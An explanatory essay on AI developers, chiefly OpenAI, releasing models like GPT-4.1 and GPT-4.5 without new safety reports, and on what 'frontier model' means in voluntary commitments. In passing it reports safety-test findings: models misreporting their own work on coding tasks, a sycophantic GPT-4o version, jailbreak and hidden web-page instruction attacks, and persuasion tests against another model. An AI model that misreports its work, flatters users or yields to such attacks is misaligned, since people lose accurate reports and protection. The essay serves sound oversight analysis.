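# "Not a frontier model": releasing AI models without a new safety report

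## Safety reports and the argument for leaving one out

In April 2025 OpenAI released a language model called GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report on it because it was "not a frontier model". A frontier model is one at the leading edge of capability. OpenAI did not count GPT-4.1 as one because its o3 and o4-mini models beat it on many benchmarks, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. AI developers usually publish a safety report with a major new model. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also released models without one that year, though not on the same grounds as OpenAI.

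### What a safety report contains

A safety report is any public document that describes a model's risks and the safety tests its developer ran. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. Google publishes a short model card for each model and puts fuller results in a technical report or a report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

The simplest part of a safety report is a set of content tests. The developer sends the model requests it should refuse, such as requests for hateful text or help with a crime, and a second language model grades the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of replies that broke no policy. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI inserts known jailbreaks, which are prompts people design to get round a model's refusals, into the same kind of request. On these tests, GPT-5's slower reasoning version avoided an unsafe answer at least 99.5% of the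 time in each of four categories. The fast version, which handles most questions, did so between 93.4% and 97.8% of the time.

Other tests measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version and the older o3 on coding tasks that contained an obstacle, and counted how often each model misreported what it had done. The rate was 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3.

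Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI runs them under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules on when it tests for severe risks and what follows from the results. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the procedure for deep research, a tool powered by an early version of o3 that searches the web and writes a long answer with citations. OpenAI tested both the product it launched and a research-only version without the launch safety training, since a model that has learned to refuse may not show what it could do. It ran the tests with and without web browsing to draw out the strongest performance. Staff then compared the scores with "indicators", which link test results to a risk level of low, medium, high or critical, and an internal Safety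 Advisory Group settled the level for each category. OpenAI rated deep research medium in all four categories it then tracked: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; and the model's autonomy.

The rating helps determine whether a model is released. Under its February 2025 rule, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. The decision also involves judgement. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as "high" in biology and chemistry, and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

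Reports usually cover outside testing too. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire on AI risk, says that more than 100 external testers tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. Together they spoke 45 languages, and some tested the model over several months. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an independent testing group.

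The three main developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, differ widely in how much they publish. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that helps readers compare models and find gaps in reporting, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card at about 28,000 words. Anthropic's cards are often longer. In *GPT 5.5* (April 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's two latest. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that a more complete report would come "once per model family".

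Researchers and policymakers use safety reports to judge what a model can do and how dangerous it is (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Commentators such as Mowshowitz go through them test by test and point out weak evidence.

### The three premises

"Not a frontier model" is shorthand for a longer argument, which has three premises:

1. Only frontier models need a new safety report.
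2. This model does not exceed a reference model, that is, an earlier or stronger model whose test results the developer already has.
3. The findings on the reference model hold for this one.

If all three are true, a new report would mostly repeat what readers can already look up, so the developer can reasonably leave it out.

OpenAI's own version of the reporting rule in premise 1 is broader. In its answers of 15 April 2025, OpenAI said that it typically releases system cards for significant releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks". Its list of past cards included one for an image generator and one for Operator, an agent product. So a model could fall short of the frontier and still need a card if it brought a new kind of risk. The rule also leaves room for dispute over what counts as significant. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*,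 by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprints a statement by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026 over the company's safety culture. Robinson said that the reports came with each major launch, but a company and its critics can disagree about whether GPT-4.1 was one.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was weaker than o3 on many benchmarks, but as Kahn and Nolan pointed out, OpenAI itself described it as stronger than GPT-4o, which already had a system card.

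A developer can conclude from premises 1 and 2 alone that its policy doesn't require a new report. Someone who wants to know whether the new model is safe also needs premise 3, which is harder to establish because a model's behaviour can change while its capability stays roughly the same. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o because it had become sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree with users, an episode OpenAI described in the GPT-5 card. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made a related objection to Google's policy of one full report per model family. He warned that models fine-tuned, or trained further, for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model.

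### What may be missing when no report appears

An absent report can mean that the developer never ran the tests, ran them but never wrote up the results in full, or wrote a full report and kept it inside the company. The difference matters for judging the risk, because without tests nobody knows what the model can do, whereas a developer that only withheld its report may know quite well, and outsiders have to take its word.

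A safety review can leave a thorough record that no outsider sees. OpenAI says a group of senior company leaders reviews the safety evaluations and safeguards before frontier models and other significant launches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by staff and another before its public release. OpenAI publishes some test scores on a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes its statement that it uses the same tests internally when it decides on deployment. VentureBeat also reported jailbreak scores for GPT-4.1 when the model reached ChatGPT.

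Deep research is the clearest case of a company running safety tests without publishing them at launch. OpenAI announced the tool on 2 February 2025 (*Introducing deep research*, 2025) and opened it to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan without a system card. When Mowshowitz asked why, OpenAI formally replied that it had run safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews on the version of o3 inside the tool, had rated it medium risk, and would publish a card when it widened access (*We're in Deep Research*). OpenAI published the card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. The tool was reaching subscribers on the $20 Plus plan that same day, according to Willison's *25th February 2025* (2025).

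The card supported OpenAI's account of the rating, and it also included findings that a one-line rating could not convey. An outside tester had used the tool to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Attacks that hid instructions in web pages had succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of text trials before OpenAI added its defences, and almost never afterwards. OpenAI said it did more human probing and automated testing before it broadened access, so some of this work came after the launch. The record was still growing during the 23 days that the public waited for it.

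Outsiders could not tell which of the three things was missing for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without a report. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, wrote that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission reckless and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. As of 17 July, when Nolan wrote, Hendrycks's post was the main public evidence of any testing.

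### Other grounds for having no new report

The releases of deep research and Grok 4 did not involve a claim that the model fell short of the frontier. That claim is one of several grounds for releasing a model without a new report, and the others need different answers.

A developer may describe a model as an experiment or a preview and hold back the full report until the final version. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on this basis and published the first model card for it three weeks later.

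**The release is a mode of a model that a safety report already covers.** OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on the Pro setting of GPT-5, which runs the same underlying model with more parallel computation, because it regarded the standard results as "strong proxies". Premise 3 is fairly secure in this case, since the model is the same, but premise 2 is less so, because the extra computation is meant to produce better answers.

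**The report is late.** OpenAI held that releasing deep research only to Pro subscribers did not oblige it to share safety information, but that releasing it to Plus or free users, or to developers through its API, would. Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, because anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool.

**The developer gives no reason.** xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card for Grok 4 existed or would appear.

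### The case for leaving a report out

Safety reports take time to produce. External testers worked on GPT-4o for months, and a document the length of the GPT-6 Astra card takes time to write and check. Small releases also come quickly. In November 2026, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included card addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and a version of GPT-6 Luna, and a separate October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from a single month. If a company had to publish a full report on each, it would need to release less often or write thinner reports.

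Readers also learn little from repeated reports. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it planned to stop publishing its standard content tests because its recent models scored close to perfectly on them, so they no longer gave a useful signal. GPT-5.1's safeguards were largely the same as GPT-5's, and OpenAI published a short addendum with updated baseline scores instead of a new card. Even Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, wrote that the decision to test GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it mattered was fine in most cases.

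The argument that a new report would repeat the last one is strongest where the tests no longer distinguish between models. On the harder content tests that OpenAI introduced alongside the standard set, GPT-5's fast version did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at avoiding threatening hate speech. A reader who assumed GPT-4o's results still held would have missed this. GPT-5 was a major release, so the example is weaker evidence about small updates.

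The argument from cost supports publishing a shorter report better than it supports publishing none. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, refers readers to an existing card for a larger model but still has its own sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in outside material, and deception of users.

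## What developers promised to report on, and what counts as a frontier model

Premise 1 is that only frontier models need a new safety report. The relevant promises are in three sets of voluntary commitments for AI companies, which governments obtained or drew up between July 2023 and May 2024. All three deal with public reporting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed two of them and have reported on how they follow the third, a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. None is legally binding, and each uses different wording for the models it covers.

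### The White House commitments, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments in full. In the sixth, the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where it is responsible to disclose them), the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

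Promises about specific models cover only those "within scope", meaning generative systems "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The test is stricter than the usual sense of "frontier", because a model that only equals the best one available is out of scope.

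It is unclear what date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, the bar stays at GPT-4's level, and most flagship models released since then are covered. The named examples and the phrase "currently released models" favour this reading. If "current" means the day of each new release, the bar rises with every advance, and only a model more powerful than all others requires a public report, so a strong model that ranks second is exempt. However, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and a bar fixed in 2023 would eventually cover quite ordinary models, which fits poorly with a policy aimed at the most powerful ones.

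Either way, the companies promised no reports on models below the bar, which supports premise 1. But a moving bar would let a company release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without a report, even if the company had never tested a comparable model. Readers would learn little about this model's behavior from the rival's report.

### The G7 code of conduct, October 2023

G7 leaders agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page that tracks the initiative. Under the code's third action, developers should publish transparency reports with meaningful information "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The expected contents are close to the White House list, with risks to human rights added.

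The code covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. It doesn't define "most advanced", list examples, or limit coverage to new models that outperform existing ones. A strong model that doesn't lead the field is probably covered, since the phrase describes a class of systems rather than the single best one.

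The code is also voluntary guidance, and developers should follow it in a manner "commensurate to the risks", which leaves them to judge how much a given release needs. They should also keep their reports up to date, so a company could reasonably handle a small release by adding to an earlier report. It would be harder to justify publishing nothing about a significant release.

OpenAI stated its own reporting rule in answers to a questionnaire about this code, part of the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, launched the framework in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round. OpenAI's rule covers significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks, which is narrower than the code. The code would also call for a report on a significant release of a new advanced model that does neither.

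### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Sixteen companies, including xAI, initially agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and updated the page on 7 February 2025 to add signatories, which may be why some press reports date the commitments to February.

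These commitments are weaker on publication than the other two texts. In AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a list of current best practices, including public reporting on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They promise to assess each frontier model's risks before deploying it, but they do not promise a report for each release or set a deadline for reporting.

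The companies also promised "public transparency" on how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They further promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses Google of breaking the second promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that tested a frontier model and published nothing about it on launch day could still argue that it had followed the exact wording of the Seoul text.

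The companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The phrase comes almost word for word from the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples, so models from several companies can be at the frontier at once. The Seoul text covers a model that ties with the leader, though the White House test would not. It does not cover a model that clearly trails the leaders. It is unclear whether it covers a model that matches the leaders in some abilities and trails them in others.

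### Four meanings of "frontier"

All three texts compare a model with the rest of the industry. Companies and lawmakers also use "frontier", or close equivalents, in three other ways.

| What "frontier" can mean | Who uses it | Is a strong model that doesn't lead the industry included? |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's most capable models | The White House, G7 and Seoul texts | Probably under the G7 code; under the Seoul text only if it matches the leaders; under the White House text only if the bar is fixed at 2023 |
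| The developer's own most capable model | OpenAI, in its case for GPT-4.1 | Only if its developer has nothing better |
| A model trained with more than a set amount of computing power | US state and EU lawmakers | Yes, if its training run was large enough |
| A model capable of causing severe harm | Developers, in their safety frameworks | Yes, if it has the dangerous capability |

Governments also use different terms. A 2023 US executive order refers to "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, these phrases and "frontier models" are not synonyms, though all are meant to address the particular problems of the most advanced systems.

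Comparing a model with all others in the industry makes sense because one more capable than any released so far may have abilities nobody has seen before. But someone has to rank the models, and rankings differ from test to test and can change within weeks.

A developer can more easily compare a model with its own best one, since it has the test results for both. But the duty to report then depends on what else the company makes. OpenAI could skip a report on a model because it had a stronger one, while a smaller company with an identical model and nothing better would have to publish one.

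A compute line, a set amount of computing power used in training, is the easiest to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. It also has some scientific basis. A UK government discussion paper explains that developers spend most of their compute on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns most of its core capabilities, and that performance at predicting text improves predictably with scale. The paper also gives two reasons for caution. Nobody can reliably predict which specific new abilities a larger model will gain, and research suggests that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for vision and language models each year. As that continues, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed line.

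Defining a frontier model by its capacity to cause severe harm comes closest to the purpose of dangerous-capability evaluations. But developers cannot use this definition to decide which models to test, because they learn a model's capacity for harm only by testing it. Even then they may underestimate it, since researchers and users often find abilities that pre-release tests missed.

### GPT-4.5

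OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview, at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and paying developers. It was OpenAI's largest model, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that OpenAI had trained it with more computing power and data than any earlier release. Yet in the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) began the section on severe risks with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model".

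OpenAI gave two reasons in the same passage. GPT-4.5 had broader knowledge and wrote better than earlier models, but it introduced no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's previous reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It also scored below the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and the earlier deep research tool, on most of the dangerous-capability evaluations.

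Hours later OpenAI deleted the line "for reasons unclear" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). VentureBeat reported that a version of the card leaked before the official announcement and that OpenAI then published a final one, so the line may have come from a draft. Kahn, however, described the line as part of the paper that OpenAI released with the model.

#### How far the test results support the label

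Test results support the comparison with deep research. GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of a set of real software faults, about 30 percentage points less than deep research. On tasks a model would need to master to gather resources on its own, such as setting up a server to run another AI model, it scored 40%, 38 points lower than deep research. On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 18%, against 28% for deep research.

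The results against o1 were closer. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on two tests of laboratory protocols, scored within a point of it on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, tied it on a set of data-science competitions, and did slightly better on a set of paid freelance programming jobs. METR, an independent testing group, had seven days of access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and placed it between GPT-4o and o1 on tests of autonomous work.

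Persuasion is the clearest exception to OpenAI's first reason. In one test, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and tried to get money out of GPT-4o, which had been given an imaginary $100. It obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model OpenAI tested, mostly by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research took more money in total. In another test, the model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without noticing the trick. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, against 24% for deep research. OpenAI called the results state of the art. They are weak evidence of danger, since the target was another AI model, and OpenAI said at the time that it was rethinking how to measure persuasion in the real world. But persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI then tracked, and GPT-4.5 was its strongest model on these tests.

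The card is also inconsistent about risk. In the introduction, OpenAI reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models, but in the conclusion it wrote that GPT-4.5 "increases certain risks".

#### What each meaning makes of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was strong but did not lead the industry overall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Early users reported that it did worse in maths, coding and logic than o1, o3-mini and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and scores posted on social media put it behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Kahn. These comparisons are informal, but they agree with OpenAI's own modest claims. The White House commitments would therefore not cover GPT-4.5 if their threshold rises as the industry advances, but would cover it if the threshold stayed at GPT-4. It was almost certainly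 one of the "most advanced" systems in the G7 sense. The Seoul definition may or may not cover it, depending on whether a model has to match the leaders in everything or only in some things.

GPT-4.5 was not OpenAI's most capable model on most of the evaluations for severe risks, though it led on persuasion and, by OpenAI's account, on general knowledge. The deleted line best fits a comparison with OpenAI's own models, since OpenAI named no others. OpenAI did not say that it was using this standard.

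GPT-4.5 was a frontier model by training compute. OpenAI has not published a compute figure, and its statement that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold does not give one. But if GPT-4.5 used more compute than any earlier OpenAI model, any compute threshold low enough to include GPT-4 would also include GPT-4.5.

OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model by its capacity for severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium risk overall, which was low enough for release. The ratings were medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The medium rating in biology meant that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a lot, but thought the ability might be an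 early sign of what was coming. It also described its results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better prompts or further training could bring out more.

#### Lambert's reading

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, disagreed with OpenAI in *GPT-4.5*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, writing that GPT-4.5 "is a frontier model, but its release is not an exciting one". His main reason was that the public had never had a bigger model to test. He guessed that it had about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-4 and twice as much training data, which would require roughly ten times the compute. He stressed that these were estimates with wide error bars and that he had no leaked information.

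Lambert agreed with OpenAI about GPT-4.5's performance. He placed it around the middle on most coding and technical tests, and said that this step up in scale had not produced a clear jump in measured capabilities. But he drew a different conclusion, calling the model "ahead of its time". Researchers had found that training a model to reason works better when the model is larger to begin with, so GPT-4.5 could serve as the base for much stronger systems, and OpenAI had probably already used it to help train others.

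This is a good argument for paying attention to compute, since tests of the released version give little information about what a developer could build from it. It is a weaker argument that the released version was itself dangerous, because OpenAI would still have to train the stronger systems and could test them separately before release.

#### What OpenAI left unexplained

OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking GPT-4.5 fell short of the frontier, but it did not define "frontier". It later withdrew the claim that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, and neither Kahn nor Lambert could report why OpenAI had included the claim or why it removed it. The two reasons were therefore the only guide to how OpenAI would apply the label to its next model. The current page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* describes the model as the company's "largest and most knowledgeable" yet.

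OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-4.5 even while the label was in place. The first version of the card ran to 31 pages and covered harmful content, jailbreaks, all four tracked risks, and outside testing by METR and Apollo Research. Some of the results could not have been guessed from those of a stronger model. On StrongReject, an academic test of how well a model resists the most effective known jailbreaks, o1 scored 0.87 out of 1. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just described as less capable than o1 on most measures of severe risk, scored 0.34, slightly worse than GPT-4o.

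## GPT-4.1: the claim and the evidence OpenAI gave

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5. This time it used the "not a frontier model" label as a reason not to publish a system card.

### From the launch to the Safety Evaluations Hub

At first, only software developers could use GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" and worked considerably better in agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The company also called GPT-4.1 its "smartest model for complex tasks", which Neowin quoted in the headline *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1, its "smartest model for complex tasks"*. The announcement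 gave results from more than 20 capability tests but none from safety tests.

OpenAI also said it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, saying that GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many key capabilities at a much lower cost. Developers who moved to GPT-4.1 would be replacing a model that had a safety report with one that did not.

On 15 April an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 had no system card because it was "not a frontier model". AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* also reported this explanation. OpenAI's own two grounds for publishing a card are an advance at the frontier and new kinds of risk, and the explanation addressed only the first.

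Some in the AI community criticized OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.1 without a new safety report, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. The critics included Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Outside researchers, including the security firm SplxAI, also began running their own tests of the model. CyberScoop covered SplxAI's work.

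On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. Michelle Pokrass, one of the model's research leads, explained in a post quoted by VentureBeat that OpenAI had meant to keep the model in the API, but users asked for it. All users got GPT-4.1 mini, which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, replaced GPT-4o mini and took over for free users once they reached their GPT-4o limit. In the same entry, OpenAI said that both models had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and directed readers to a new website, the Safety Evaluations Hub, for the results.

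Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly said that month that GPT-4.1 added no new modality (a type of input or output, such as sound) and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This was a better argument than the one OpenAI gave in April, because the lack of a new modality is relevant to whether the model poses new risks as well as to whether it is a frontier model.

Releasing GPT-4.1 without a new safety report is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position on deep research in February, when it treated an API release as a reason to share safety information. GPT-4.1 was available to developers through the API from its first day. However, OpenAI may never have meant its February position as a general rule.

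GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT for nine months. OpenAI retired it there on 13 February 2026 and left it in the API.

### How GPT-4.1 compared with tested models

Premise 2 is that the new model does not exceed a reference model. In the launch announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with four larger models that already had system cards: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini at their highest setting. These are some of the scores.

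| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 35.1% | 32.6% | 37.3% | 32.1% | 18.0% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider polyglot, diff) | 52.9% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
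| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Following instructions over a conversation (MultiChallenge) | 38.3% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| Finding the right passage in a long text (OpenAI-MRCR) | 57.2% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 22.1% | 18.7% |
| Calling software functions (ComplexFuncBench) | 65.5% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 17.6% |

GPT-4o cannot serve as the reference model, because GPT-4.1 beat it on every test in the announcement except function calling, where GPT-4o led by one point. GPT-4.1 led by 21.4 points on fixing real software faults. Its lead on the science questions may be smaller than reported, since OpenAI noted that a different method of extracting the answers raises GPT-4o's score from about 46% to 54%, but GPT-4.1 would still lead comfortably.

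GPT-4.5 is a closer match for GPT-4.1. Of the 24 tests with a score for both models, GPT-4.5 did better on 16, GPT-4.1 did better on seven, and they tied on one. Several margins are under a point. OpenAI writes that GPT-4.1 is 26.6 points ahead of GPT-4.5 at fixing software bugs, but the scores in its table are 16.6 points apart, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

The older reasoning models were stronger overall, mainly in maths and science. o1 beat GPT-4.1 on 17 of 25 tests, and o3-mini beat it on 11 of 21, close to an even split. By the usual meaning of "more capable", GPT-4.1 trailed at least one model with a published system card, and a defender of OpenAI could have cited o1 as an example on launch day.

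The test on software faults complicates OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 outscored all four tested models that OpenAI chose for comparison. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions would not run on its systems, but counting all 23 as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%, which is still the highest. OpenAI had itself used this test, along with the one on freelance jobs, to judge severe risk in GPT-4.5's card.

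A stronger model already existed. Deep research, built on an early version of o3, had fixed about 68% of the software faults. OpenAI released the finished o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. Premise 2 holds for general capability when GPT-4.1 is compared with o3.

#### Abilities that the earlier models lacked

GPT-4.1 could also take in up to a million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads) at once, compared with 128,000 for earlier GPT-4o models. A million tokens is more than eight copies of the entire codebase of React, a widely used tool for building websites. OpenAI said it had trained the model to use the full length reliably.

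GPT-4.1 had mixed results on long inputs. It found a single hidden sentence wherever it was placed in a text of a million tokens. When it had to pick the right one of two similar passages, its score fell from 57.2% at 128,000 tokens to 46.3% at a million. On a test that requires tracing links through a large network, its score fell from 61.7% on shorter inputs to 19% on inputs above 128,000 tokens. Only the GPT-4.1 models have scores at these lengths, so they can't be compared with older models there. ChatGPT users did not get the longer window in May, VentureBeat noted, so only developers using the API had it.

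Heidecke's statement about modality is correct, as far as the announcement shows. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, a news item that covered GPT-4.1 and o3 together, describes all the new models as taking in text and images and producing text. But the ability to handle longer inputs is also new, and neither a list of modalities nor a general ranking by intelligence would capture it.

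The same item notes that OpenAI did not disclose the models' size, design, training data or training methods. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether GPT-4.1 used enough training compute to count as a frontier model, or how closely it is related to GPT-4o. Its relationship to GPT-4o matters more for premise 3, because a light revision of a tested model is more likely to behave like it.

### What the public could consult on 14 April

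The May explanation uses o3 as its reference model, but o3 had no system card when GPT-4.1 came out. For two days, nobody could check the argument against o3's tests. The spokesperson made the claim on the second day.

OpenAI had published several system cards shortly before GPT-4.1, covering o1 (December 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), and deep research and GPT-4.5 (both February 2025). The deep research card was the best substitute for the missing one because it covered an early version of o3. If that system was only a medium risk, it is reasonable to think that GPT-4.1, a weaker model, was no riskier. But OpenAI did not mention deep research or o3 in the launch announcement, so readers had to make the comparison themselves.

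In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI says that its reasoning models can think through its safety policies before they respond to a possibly unsafe request. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and answers without this step. o3's results on refusals and jailbreaks are therefore a poor guide to GPT-4.1's, even if its results on dangerous capabilities are a good upper limit. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are closer comparisons for behaviour, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at almost everything OpenAI measured.

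### The safety results OpenAI published in May

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) says that a system card records a model's safety scores at launch, while the Hub lets the company update them afterwards. VentureBeat reported GPT-4.1's scores, each out of 1.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard content requests | How often the model's replies break no policy | 0.99 |
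| Harder content requests | The same, on requests OpenAI made more difficult | 0.86 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | How well it resists jailbreaks that human testers wrote | 0.96 |
| StrongReject | How well it resists the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each request | 0.23 |
| System against user instructions | How often it obeys the higher-ranking instruction when the two conflict | 0.71 |
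| SimpleQA | Accuracy on short factual questions, without web access | 0.40 |
| PersonQA | Accuracy on questions about people, without web access | 0.63 |

The first score is not very informative. eWeek found that most of OpenAI's models also scored 0.99 on the Hub, and that only some older ones scored slightly lower. Scores on the harder requests vary more. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave equivalent scores of 0.8 for GPT-4o, 0.9 for o3-mini and 0.93 for o1-mini. GPT-4.1 would come between GPT-4o and the reasoning models, if OpenAI had not changed the test in the meantime.

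The two jailbreak scores don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The human-sourced score covers a whole collection of prompts from testing sessions. StrongReject counts only the techniques that work best against each request, so the 0.23 reflects how well the model resists a determined attacker who has tried many techniques and kept the most effective. VentureBeat read the higher score as a sign of robust safety in typical use, which is fair, although jailbreak tests aren't mainly about typical users.

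On StrongReject, GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 and even GPT-4o mini, VentureBeat reported. It also scored below GPT-4.5's 0.34 from February and GPT-4o's slightly higher score. Scores from different documents may not be comparable, since OpenAI used a different scoring method for StrongReject in o3's own card. But if the February and May scores are comparable, GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o and easier to jailbreak, and a reader who relied on GPT-4o's card would have been wrong about both.

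The score of 0.71 matters most to developers. OpenAI ranks the instructions a model receives, and the standing rules in the system message outrank a user's requests. When the two conflicted in OpenAI's test, GPT-4.1 followed the wrong one in 29% of cases. OpenAI designed the test around such conflicts, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But a company that builds a customer service agent on GPT-4.1 needs the model to keep to its rules when a customer pushes against them, and OpenAI had promoted the model for this kind of work.

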